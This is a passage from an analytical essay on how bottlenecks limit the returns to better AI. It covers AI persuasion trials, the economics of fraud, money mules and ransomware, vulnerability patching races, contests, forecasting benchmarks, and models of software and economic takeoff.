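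Later conversations with the same person probably won't all work as well as the first, because the best arguments will no longer be new. Repetition can even backfire. In a study described by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 845 people repeatedly saw messages about climate change. Those who distrusted scientific authority found the messages increasingly tiring and became less likely to support action.

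Velez and colleagues saw no clear growth in the effect over their eight weeks. But even the third of participants with the most predicted openings averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations, so the trial couldn't test what weekly persuasion would do. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of a short article or video could last up to a week, and concluded that an experiment able to detect such effects accumulating would need an unrealistic number of people.

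Most of the change disappears without repetition. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Long-term influence therefore depends heavily on how often an assistant can return to a subject without annoying its user, which nobody has measured over a period of years.

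### When a few listeners are enough

Mass persuasion multiplies a small d by a large N, but some persuaders need to convince only one person. If a minister is choosing between two hospital plans, an adviser who raises one plan's chance of being chosen from 50 to 60 percent may affect more lives than a campaign that wins 57,000 votes. The minister also has to read something before deciding, so e may be close to one.

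The trials are a poor guide to persuading officials because they tested members of the public. Officials usually know more about their subject, and they have staff who check claims and lobbyists who argue the other side. In the contest with human experts, AI's advantage was smaller among listeners who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. That difference is too small to suggest that expertise makes anyone immune to persuasion. Influence over a few officials could also be a route to power.

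Fraud also depends on the few listeners who pay, not on the average listener. Suppose a successful swindle brings in $1,000. If a worker's time costs $10 per conversation, the swindler breaks even when one listener in 100 pays. An AI conversation cost Chen and colleagues about five cents, and at that price one in 20,000 is enough. Cheap AI can therefore make fraud profitable even if it is no more persuasive than a person, because the swindler can afford thousands of conversations with people who refuse. The swindler still has to reach them through phone networks and platforms that try to block such messages.

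### Rivals and distrust

In Lin and colleagues' American trial, the pro-Harris AI raised support for Harris by 2.1 points and the pro-Trump AI raised support for Trump by 1.4. If both campaigns used such systems and reached equally many voters, the two effects would mostly cancel out. A campaign gains a lot only while its rival lacks the same tools or can't reach the same people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that equal access would still leave some influence with AI companies, which can decide what positions their models will argue for.

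Audiences have been slow to protect themselves. Chen and colleagues' chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a human, and listeners in the contest with debaters could hardly tell which persuaders made more false claims. Suspicion of bias seems to protect people better than suspicion of machines. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that ChatGPT was less able to correct people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased.

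Such distrust harms a company that wants people to use its assistant every day. It matters less to a swindler, who needs to deceive each victim only once and can start the next conversation under a different name.

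## Hacking: finding flaws, cashing out and patching

Hacking for profit has three stages. The hacker finds a flaw, such as a programming mistake or a careless employee's password, uses it to get in, and then turns that access into money. AI should help most with the first two stages, because a hacker usually learns quickly there whether an attempt has worked. The third depends on other parties, who may be banks, accomplices or the victims themselves.

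Different groups often handle different stages. Tyler Moore, who studies online crime, says in Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers* that one group may take over websites while others send spam and hire people to move the money. When such groups buy from one another, the prices give some idea of which stage's services are scarce.

### Why stolen passwords are cheap

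Thieves have charged about $5 for the login to a bank account holding $5,000, according to Softpedia's *Researchers Bank Fraudsters Steal from Mules Not Account Holders*. If emptying an account were easy, other thieves would have paid much more. Some of the discount may reflect logins that no longer work, but even if nine in ten were useless, a working one would cost only $50, or 1 percent of the balance.

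Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, explain why a thief needs more than a stolen bank password to get away with the money. American rules guarantee that consumers get their money back after such a theft, and a bank can reverse a transfer that its customer disputes. The thief therefore needs a "mule", someone who accepts the stolen money and sends it on in a way that nobody can reverse. Many mules think they have found an ordinary job.

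Suppose a thief transfers $5,000 from a hacked account to a mule, who keeps $500 and sends $4,500 abroad. When the account's owner complains, the bank takes the $5,000 back from the mule, so the thief has in effect robbed the mule of $4,500. *Phishing and Money Mules*, an earlier paper by the same two researchers, concludes that the bottleneck in online fraud is recruiting mules rather than stealing passwords.

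*On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012) recounts the journalist Brian Krebs's objection that the main victims are small and medium-sized businesses, which have to bear such losses themselves. This is a good objection to the claim that mules bear the losses, but a weaker one to the claim about scarcity, because a thief who robs a business also has to get the money out of the banking system.

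Suppose, using invented numbers, that a gang breaks into accounts that hold $5,000 each. It can recruit 40 money mules a month at a 10 percent commission, or 80 at 40 percent, and each mule can move money only once before the bank notices.

| Break-ins per month | Mules used | Commission | Mules' income | Gang's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 10% | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| 200 | 40 | 10% | $20,000 | $180,000 |
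| 200 | 80 | 40% | $160,000 | $240,000 |

With ten times as many break-ins, the gang earns at most 2.7 times as much. Half of the extra money goes to the mules because they are now scarce, much as a skilled fund manager keeps the gains when investors are plentiful.

Gangs have found ways to get more mules. SecurityWeek describes accomplices who flew to the United States on temporary visas, opened accounts with fake passports and waited for the transfers. A persuasive AI could probably also recruit mules by posing as an employer. That would raise the cap, but each new mule would still need an account, and banks would close accounts that received stolen money.

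### The banks behind spam

Sellers of counterfeit goods have a similar problem. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected three months of spam data and made more than 100 purchases from the advertised sites. They found that a handful of banks handled payments for 95 percent of the medicines, replica goods and software advertised. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) lists the three banks' locations as Azerbaijan, Latvia and St. Kitts and Nevis.

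A spammer who loses a website can set up another, but needs a bank's cooperation to take card payments. Switching banks was expensive, so spammers rarely did it. Better-written spam would have brought in more customers, but the business would still have depended on those banks.

Virus Bulletin doubted that closing the three banks would end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. The 95 percent figure measures how concentrated the payments were, not how hard the banks would have been to replace. If a fourth bank would have taken the business for a slightly higher fee, the reliance on three banks was only a weak limit on spam.

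### More ransomware attacks, about the same income

Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files, or threaten to publish them, and demand payment, usually in cryptocurrency. Nobody can reverse such a payment, so the gang doesn't need a money mule to receive it or a bank that accepts cards. The gang's income depends mainly on whether victims are willing to pay.

The best-known estimates of ransomware payments come from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Gangs claimed 50 percent more attacks in 2025 than in the previous year, but only 28 percent of victims paid, the lowest share on record, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*.

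| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total paid, first estimate | $813 million | $820 million |
| Total paid, later estimate | $892 million | About $900 million (expected) |
| Median payment | $12,738 | $59,556 |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* compares the first estimate for 2025 with a later estimate for 2024. If we compare the first estimates for both years, payments rose by about 1 percent, but income per claimed attack still fell by about a third. Corsin Carmichael, founder of the research firm eCrime.ch, says in Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* that attackers seem to be "working harder for diminishing returns."

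However, gangs usually name victims in public to punish them for not paying. If fewer victims paid, the number of public claims could rise even if the number of attacks stayed the same. The evidence that victims have become less willing to pay is also mixed. In Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by a security company, 48 percent of the victims whose data the attackers had encrypted paid, close to the average of the past four years. This figure may be compatible with the earlier one, because only 56 percent of the attacks in the survey encrypted data. If nobody else paid, about 27 percent of all the victims did.

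Among victims who did pay in 2025, the median payment rose almost fivefold, according to TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*. A gang that used AI to pick richer victims, or to find their most embarrassing files, might therefore gain more than one that broke into more companies. But all known ransomware payments in 2025 came to only about an eighth of the roughly $6.6 billion a year that the Medallion fund could earn by trading.

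### When flaws arrive faster than fixes

Defenders have bottlenecks too, and these can help attackers. After somebody finds a flaw, programmers have to write a fix, called a patch, and the people who run the software have to install it. Suppose a team can fix ten flaws a month. If researchers report eight a month, the team keeps up. If AI raises the number of reports to 20 a month, the team will have 120 unfixed flaws after a year, and attackers with similar AI may find many of them.

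In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable. This program, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in free use of the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished the model's ability to find flaws from its ability to exploit them.

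Mythos Preview showed a clear improvement in exploiting flaws. It was around seven months ahead of the trend on an index that combined about 15 tests, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, also found a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 major organizations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company in the program, said the newest models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. But the organizations were also spending far more on finding flaws, and Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same ones.

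Mythos Preview found much less in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. The model may have been no better, or there may have been few flaws left to find. The second possibility would be somewhat encouraging for defenders, because a program that changes slowly has a limited number of flaws and a thorough search could remove most of them. However, most software gets less attention than curl, and new code introduces new flaws.

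Epoch AI thinks the main practical advantage of Mythos Preview for defenders may be that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at distinguishing serious flaws from minor ones. This would help because maintainers have little time. If each report takes an hour to check, raising the share of real reports from one in five to four in five would cut the checking time per real flaw from five hours to an hour and a quarter, though maintainers would still have to write the fix.

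### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs about 70 percent of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in it in 2024, but the bugs stayed unfixed because nobody knew how to exploit them. In 2026, the security firm Calif used AI to help develop working attacks. Two of the flaws, together called PHP2Shell, had been in the software for more than a decade.

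Maintainers who are short of time reasonably start with the flaws that attackers can use. When AI gets better at exploiting flaws, bugs that were safe to ignore can become urgent, so the workload grows even if nobody finds anything new. PHP's maintainers had little spare capacity. The language's foundation is short of money and has about as many contributors as before, while bug reports are increasing.

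The foundation spent months getting fixes to the biggest web hosts before it released them to everyone on October 21. The flaw stayed largely secret, but Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports attempted attacks from October 17. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports that a day after the release, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, and German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked.

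According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, by October 26 attackers had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had set up to be easy targets, but nobody had reported widespread break-ins. Palo Alto Networks had also withdrawn a statement that linked the flaws to an attack on a European government agency. The headline of a later article, Ferreira (2026), *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, says the attack "ravages servers". But a month after that, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the industry had overreacted, which suggests that there had been no wave of successful attacks.

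The early fixes probably helped, and so did the difficulty of writing an attack that worked on many differently configured servers. But the head of the security company Trail of Bits said the company had an unpublished attack that worked reliably on ordinary configurations. The mild outcome therefore depended partly on who developed a reliable attack first, so it is weak evidence about what will happen next time.

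The patching also continued long after October. According to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, PHP versions 8.1 and older get no official fix, so their users have to upgrade or find other protection. In November, researchers disclosed a related flaw that reopened the same route (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*).

### How much does an attacker gain from speed?

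A patch can also help attackers, because it shows them what was wrong. In July 2026, WordPress, a popular tool for building websites, released an emergency fix for a flaw. Attackers were using the flaw about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026).

Suppose that half of the sites that still need a patch install it each week.

| Time from patch to attack | Sites still exposed |
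|---|---|
| 30 days | 5% |
| 7 days | 50% |
| 90 minutes | 99.4% |
| 1 minute | Almost 100% |

An attacker who needs 90 minutes instead of 30 days has about 20 times as many targets. Cutting the time to one minute adds less than 1 percent more, so attackers have almost nothing left to gain from speed. Defenders still have a lot to gain. If half of the sites still exposed installed the patch each hour, only about a third would remain exposed after 90 minutes. Automatic updates can work that fast, but many companies test a patch before installing it because a bad one can take down their systems.

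### Damage doesn't need a payout

Limits on what criminals earn do not limit the harm they cause. Average recovery costs in Sophos's survey were $1.7 million per incident. If 100 organizations each had that recovery cost and 28 of them paid the 2025 median ransom, the gangs would collect about $1.7 million while the victims spent $170 million on recovery. The real gap is smaller, because a median does not reflect a few enormous ransoms and the two figures come from different groups of victims. But organizations that refuse to pay still have to repair their systems, so a lower payment rate protects them only if it discourages attacks. The PHP flaws disrupted services even without confirmed break-ins, and Constantin reports that Japanese banks went offline.

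Spies want information and saboteurs want to disable something, so neither needs a money mule, a bank or a victim who pays. Finding and using flaws may therefore be the scarce stages for them. AI that makes those stages ten times as productive might help a bank thief little but an intelligence agency a great deal. The 2026 International AI Safety Report records cases of state-level attackers using AI for partly autonomous attacks, according to Fox in *5 Takes on Mythos*.

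Spies and saboteurs face other limits. A spy has to find the few useful documents among millions, though AI is good at that. A government that shuts down a rival's power grid risks retaliation, which may be why governments with this ability seldom use it. Better hacking doesn't remove that risk unless it also makes the attacker harder to identify.

### Why weak links may speed up the harms

The economist Charles Jones uses weak links to argue that AI will take a long time to transform economic growth, but in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) he adds that they may speed up the risks. Breaking one essential part can stop everything, even though improving one may achieve little. He gives the financial system and a virology laboratory as examples of what a malicious user of AI might hack.

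The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts that the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because rubber seals became brittle in the cold. Better engines could not have made up for the failed seals.

In the two-task formula for output, if the elasticity of substitution between the tasks is one-half, making one task 100 times as fast only about doubles output, but making it 100 times as slow cuts output by 98 percent. If the tasks were perfect substitutes, the same slowdown would cut output by only about half.

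An attacker can stop a service by breaking any one of its essential parts, so defenders have to protect all of them. Suppose a service has 50 such parts, and an attacker who tries all of them has the same independent chance of breaking each one. If that chance is 0.1 percent, the attacker has a 5 percent chance of stopping the service. If AI raises the chance for each part to 1 percent, the chance of stopping the service rises to 39 percent.

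This argument is good for the first hours of an attack but gets weaker over time. When one payment network fails, shops can take cash or use another network while engineers repair the first one. The total damage depends on how long the repair takes. If each of the 50 parts also had an independent backup that was equally hard to break, the 39 percent chance would fall to about 0.5 percent. But the same attack may also break a backup that runs the same software, which is why a flaw in something as common as PHP is so worrying.

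Defenders can also shut down a criminal business by denying it something it depends on. A spammer who needs a website, a supplier and a bank goes out of business if the bank refuses to process payments, however good the spam is. Cutting off payments does not stop a saboteur, so defenders have to act earlier, by patching flaws and limiting what an intruder can reach, or rely on the threat of punishment.

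## When the caps do not bind

When the prize depends on who comes first, better thinking can be very valuable even if it improves the work only slightly. For example, a company may avoid ruinous losses by installing a patch an hour before attackers reach its servers instead of an hour after.

### Contests and luck

In a simple contest, two players compete for a prize and the higher score wins. One player is better by an edge of Δ. Luck also raises or lowers each player's score by a typical amount, σ. If luck follows a bell curve, the better player wins with probability

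Φ(Δ/(σ√2))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The √2 is there because both players have luck, so the gap between their scores varies more than either score does.

| Typical luck, σ | Edge of 1 | Edge of 2 | Edge of 1, total of 25 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.8% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 | 76% | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 4 | 57% | 64% | 81% |
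| 10 | 53% | 56% | 64% |

When luck plays very little part, a player with an edge of 1 wins almost every time, and doubling the edge adds almost nothing. When luck is ten times the edge, the better player wins only slightly more than half the time. Repetition restores the advantage, because over 25 rounds the total edge grows 25-fold while typical luck grows only fivefold. A slight edge is therefore more useful to an insurer who prices thousands of policies than to a government deciding whether to fight one war.

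*Some comments on the Rating system*, from the international chess federation (FIDE), gives a formula for how much a rating lead is worth. A player rated D points above an opponent should average 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A player with a 400-point lead should therefore score about 91 percent of the available points. In the bell-curve formula, that score corresponds to an edge of 1.9 times the typical luck.

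A contest still has a cap, because nobody can win more than the whole prize. The advantage an AI gives also disappears if the opponent gets the same AI.

### Superstars

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), Sherwin Rosen explained how small differences in talent can produce enormous differences in income. A recording lets one singer serve the whole market, and listeners have little reason to buy a slightly worse singer's recording when they can hear the best singer for the same price.

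*Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (Gabaix and Landier, 2008) applies a similar idea to chief executives. In its model, the most talented managers run the largest firms. Replacing the 250th-best chief executive with the best would raise a firm's value by only 0.016 percent, yet the best one earns over 500 percent more. At a firm worth $500 billion, 0.016 percent is $80 million. The firm is the complement, because its size makes a tiny difference in talent valuable. Executive pay in America and the market value of large companies both rose sixfold between 1980 and 2003, and the model can explain the whole rise in pay without any improvement in the executives.

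However, Gabaix and Landier inferred the 0.016 percent from pay rather than measuring it directly, assuming that firms compete for managers and pay them what they are worth. If boards overpay, pay is a poor guide to talent. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, also disputes Rosen's account, arguing that fans enjoy an artist more when they can discuss the artist with other people, so luck can turn one of many equally good artists into a star. If Adler is right, a slightly better AI might fail to win a market whose customers have already settled on another one.

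### Does mathematical difficulty limit AI?

The writer Ramez Naam argued against a sudden leap in AI on the grounds that, for many problems, a small increase in size requires a huge increase in computing, so a much more powerful AI might solve only slightly larger problems. Gwern Branwen replied in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that this would make the consequences small only if three other things were also true: only exact solutions count, slightly better solutions earn only slightly larger rewards, and small rewards never accumulate.

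Approximate solutions are often good enough. Finding the shortest route through many cities can take an impossible amount of computing, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.05 percent longer than the shortest possible.

Small improvements can also bring large rewards. Gwern mentions shipping companies, whose profits are only a few percent of their revenue. If a company takes in $100 million and spends $97 million, an AI that cuts its costs by 1.5 percent raises its profit by almost half.

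Gwern's chess example shows how an edge accumulates over a match. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882, and the best program in 2016 was rated about 3358, so the program should score 94 percent against him. Gwern calculates that it would win 99.8 percent of five-game matches. The calculation treats the score as a win rate, although top players often draw. If the program won 88 percent of its games and drew the rest, its average score would be the same, and it would fail to win only about one match in 40,000.

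This is a good reply to Naam, but it is weaker evidence about markets and medicine, because chess involves little luck and both players can see the whole board. Gwern also argues that an investing edge of 1 percent a year is worth a billionaire's fortune, but on a $10,000 account it is worth $100 a year, and the edge shrinks as the fund grows. The shipping company would keep its extra profit only until its rivals made the same savings and cut their prices. Gwern accepts that AI has limits, and concludes that anyone who wants to set one has to show how computing power affects performance and how performance affects economic or military results.

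### How predictable is the future?

Forecasting is a harder case for Gwern's argument than chess, because there may not be enough information for anyone to work out the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor predict for this reason that AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting elections. So far AI has roughly caught up with good human forecasters, which fits their view but doesn't confirm it.

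On the forecasting website Metaculus, people compete against AI programs called bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of professional forecasters. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
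| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. Individual professionals still took the top four places. Adding more bots made the bot team worse, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objects in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and answered different questions from the newer AIs. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. Metaculus offers a more direct comparison, though Hatch points out that its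 professionals are not Good Judgment's superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that AI has not equaled superforecasters in the company's client work, though it calls the sample small.

AI may be getting better at forecasting largely because it is thorough. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI can do research in half an hour that would take a human forecaster a week. For one question, a bot from Preseen, a company de Neufville works with, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

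More research helps only if the answer is there to find. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) uses a standard result to set a limit. If an event has M possible outcomes, and the available information leaves H bits of uncertainty, every forecaster will pick the wrong outcome with a probability of at least

(H − 1)/log₂ M

A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, so 16 equally likely outcomes have four bits. If all the available information removes one of those bits, no forecaster can be right more than half the time. If that information leaves eight equally likely outcomes, the best forecaster will be right only one time in eight. But the limit depends on the information, and a clever forecaster may know where to get more.

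Nobody knows the limit on how accurately world events can be forecast, as *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) acknowledges, but it clearly varies by subject. The Brier score, the average squared error of a probability forecast, is 0.25 for someone who always answers 50 percent to yes-or-no questions. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* reports that prediction markets improved on this by only 0.04 for sports, while Metaculus professionals improved on it by 0.13 for mostly geopolitical questions. Sports leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched, which makes games harder to predict.

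The same essay estimates how well the best possible AI might forecast. It assumes the AI's lead over people would resemble some earlier improvement, such as the lead of chess programs over grandmasters. If a market gave a 50 percent chance to an event that later happened, the AI would on average have given it 54 to 62 percent. These figures come from loose analogies, so the true limit could be well outside that range.

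Those gains are larger than they look, because the average includes events where the AI favored the wrong outcome. If the AI's probabilities are accurate and it is equally confident every time, an average of 54 percent means it favors the right outcome about 64 percent of the time, and an average of 62 percent means it does so about 74 percent of the time. Such an AI would be very valuable to anyone with hundreds of similar decisions to make, but it would still often be wrong about individual elections.

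### Results that pay only when complete

A taxi that can drive itself on 99 percent of trips still needs a driver on board for every trip if nobody can tell in advance which ones will go wrong. Improving from 90 to 99 percent therefore saves no wages, and the operator can stop paying drivers only once the taxi can also handle the last 1 percent.

Long chains of reasoning have a similar threshold. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and an AI has the same independent chance of getting each one right.

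| Chance of getting each step right | Chance that the whole proof is right |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

Raising the chance of getting each step right from 95 to 99 percent makes a 100-step proof about 60 times as likely to succeed. Running more copies can also help if the results are quick to check. Even at 95 percent per step, a thousand independent attempts would almost certainly include a correct proof, and a proof checker could find it. This doesn't work for clinical trials, because a drug company can't run a thousand Phase III trials to find one success.

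In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). A proof also settles the many other statements that mathematicians had already shown to follow from the hypothesis. A year earlier, someone measuring the return to better AI on this problem could have concluded that it was zero. Flat results can therefore mean either that an actor has reached a cap or that it is still below a threshold. Once the problem is solved, the return drops again, because a second proof is worth much less unless it explains more.

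### Moving to the next field

An actor that reaches a cap in one field can put its extra thinking into another. For example, a company might have 14,000 AI agents that could work in trading, software or drug design. In the table, x is the number of agents, in thousands, already working in a field. All the figures are invented.

| Field | Gain from another thousand agents, in $ million a year | Best use of 14,000 agents | Income | Most the field can pay |
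|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | 12 − 2x | 4,000 | $32 million | $36 million |
| Software | 10 − x | 6,000 | $42 million | $50 million |
| Drug design | 6 − 0.5x | 4,000 | $20 million | $36 million |
| Total | | 14,000 | $94 million | $122 million |

With this division, the gain from adding agents has fallen to $4 million per thousand in every field. If the rate were $6 million in software and $4 million in trading, the company could earn more by moving some agents from trading to software. This is the rule of equal marginal returns: an actor does best when the last unit of effort earns the same everywhere.

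If the company could only trade, it would earn at most $36 million and have no use for 8,000 of its agents. Access to all three fields raises its income to $94 million. With 28,000 agents, it would reach all three caps and earn $122 million. It would need a fourth field to earn more.

Set-up costs limit this strategy more than the table shows. Without drug design, the company could earn $84.7 million from trading and software. Drug design brings in $20 million but adds only $9.3 million to the total, because the agents assigned to it have to give up other work. If the necessary laboratories and licenses cost more than $9.3 million a year, the company would earn more by staying out. Delay also reduces the value of drug income, since at an interest rate of 10 percent, $20 million that arrives in ten years is worth only $7.7 million today.

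Betting on the prediction market Kalshi provides a small real example. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a founder's account of an AI that turned $35 into $2 million there in seven months. A bettor can often put only a few thousand dollars into a mispriced market before the price corrects, but an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week. Another seven months at the same rate of growth would have produced over $100 billion. The founder did not expect to repeat that growth, because the AI had already made the easiest profits and others with similar AIs were competing for the rest.

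Many of the remaining markets are also expensive to trade in. A high-speed trader commenting on Astral Codex Ten gave the example of a market where the best offer to buy is at 20 percent and the best offer to sell is at 80. Someone who knows the true chance is 60 percent would lose money on average by accepting either price.

Some caps apply to several fields at once. Trading, software and drug design all use the same chips and electricity, so a shortage can hold back a company in all three. Trust is another shared input. If customers learn that a company's assistant has been manipulating them, they may also stop buying its accounting software, and banks may refuse to deal with it.

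### Selling thought instead of using it

An AI developer can sell its models to a law firm that already has clients, a hospital that has patients and a factory that has machines, instead of entering each field itself. Each buyer supplies its own complements and pays most of the cost of deploying the AI. When one buyer reaches a cap, the developer can sell to another.

The writer Benjamin Todd put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. That is not far below the rough estimate of $125 billion to $250 billion a year for what a perfect forecaster could make from American share trading, even though the companies' models are far from perfect. But the comparison overstates how well the companies are doing, because the trading figure is profit, while their revenue also has to cover chips, electricity and staff.

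Business customers reportedly now provide more than half of OpenAI's revenue, according to AI Forecast Ledger. This makes sense if complements matter, since a business usually has more data, equipment and customers to combine with AI than a person at home.

Selling forecasts can also be easier to expand than betting on them. The AI forecasting company FutureSearch estimated the chance that a project would halve the rate of colds by 2040. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8, whereas a team of human superforecasters might take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. A charity could use that forecast even if nobody wanted to bet on the question.

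Competition limits how much of the gain a seller can keep. If an AI saves an accounting firm $200,000 a year, the firm might pay nearly that much for it. But if three developers offer similar AIs, the price will fall towards the cost of running them, and the firm will keep most of the savings. OpenAI and Anthropic had released cheaper models by August 2026 in response to Chinese competitors. Total revenue can still grow if lower prices bring in enough new uses.

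### Buying or inventing the missing input

An actor can use money it earns in one field to pay for the complements it lacks in another. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised over $93 billion. At $2 billion per approved drug, that would pay to develop about 46 drugs, although the company also needs money for chips and much else.

Intelligence can also change which complements are necessary. Gwern gives the example of warehouse robots that navigate less well than people. The owner can put barcodes on the floor so the robots always know where they are. A farmer who cannot predict next summer's rain can likewise build a reservoir. Both solutions avoid a difficult problem of perception or prediction, but somebody has to pay for and build them.

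Automated laboratories could raise the cap on experiments. A laboratory that now works eight hours a day could do up to three times as much if robots ran it around the clock. The gain would be smaller for experiments that already run overnight, and automation would not shorten the week that some cells need to grow.

Building more laboratories also takes time. Suppose each one costs $10 million and earns $2 million a year. A company that reinvests all its income can increase its number of laboratories by 20 percent a year, doubling it in about four years. If AI cuts the cost of an equally good laboratory to $5 million, the number grows by 40 percent a year and doubles in about two. Better thinking can therefore make a cap rise faster even when it cannot increase this year's output. Growth will slow if additional laboratories earn less than the first ones, or if the company has to wait for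 construction workers, equipment and permits.

Money helps less when the missing input is time or a person's consent. Insilico can pay for more hospitals to join its rentosertib trial, but it can't shorten the year of treatment or make patients volunteer.

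## What the caps imply for the speed of AI takeoff

People use "takeoff" for two events that need not happen together. In a software takeoff, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and progress in AI keeps accelerating. In an economic takeoff, the output of the whole economy accelerates. Incomes that now double every 35 years might then double every five. A software takeoff could happen inside a few data centers, but an economic takeoff would also require more houses, electricity and medical care.

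### How far could a software takeoff go?

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the feedback loop behind a software takeoff, in which better AI systems act as extra research staff. Tadepalli's central estimates put this loop just above the threshold at which it keeps accelerating, though the uncertainty is wide.

Even above the threshold, progress would not accelerate forever. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that building a new generation of AI probably takes some minimum time. Suppose a developer now needs six months per generation, and each generation takes 10 percent less time than the last. Without a minimum, infinitely many generations would fit into five years. If no generation can take less than a month, the developer reaches that limit after a little over four years and then produces 12 generations a year, which is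 extremely fast but no longer accelerating. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that progress is also limited by how much of the work researchers can do at the same time.

Better AI could also help design better chips, and the money it earns could pay for more chip factories. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates that the chance of each feedback loop sustaining acceleration by itself is about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These are judgments based on qualitative arguments. The loops most likely to sustain acceleration are also the slowest, because a developer can retrain a model in months, while replacing the machines that print advanced chips can take decades.

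### The argument for a slow economic takeoff

Economists who expect a slow economic takeoff usually rely on an argument like this:

1. Producing what people want requires many essential tasks.
2. Some of those tasks will resist automation for decades.
3. Nobody will quickly find a way to do without them.
4. Economic growth will therefore rise gradually, even if AI improves very fast.

Much of the theory comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), in which Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones compared partial with full automation. Under partial automation, growth can stay steady indefinitely if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Machines do more of the work each year, but what they produce becomes cheap, so spending shifts towards the tasks that still need people.

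This may describe the past fairly well. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870 (Conversable Economist, 2026), and neither electricity nor computers changed that rate for long. Perhaps each major invention only kept growth from slowing.

Full automation removes the brake. If machines do every task, output is Y = AK, where K is the stock of machines and A is how much each unit of it produces. If the economy invests a share s of its output and a share δ of its machines wears out each year, both machines and output grow at a rate of

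sA − δ

Jones and Tonetti assume an investment rate of 20 percent, a depreciation rate of 5 percent and a capital stock worth 2.5 years of output, which makes A equal to 0.4. With these values, an economy with no human tasks would grow by 3 percent a year. If A doubled, it would grow by 11 percent, and if A doubled again, by 27 percent. Machines that also did the research would keep raising A, and income in the model could then become infinite on a definite date. Land, energy or raw materials would run short first, so the model must stop applying before that date.

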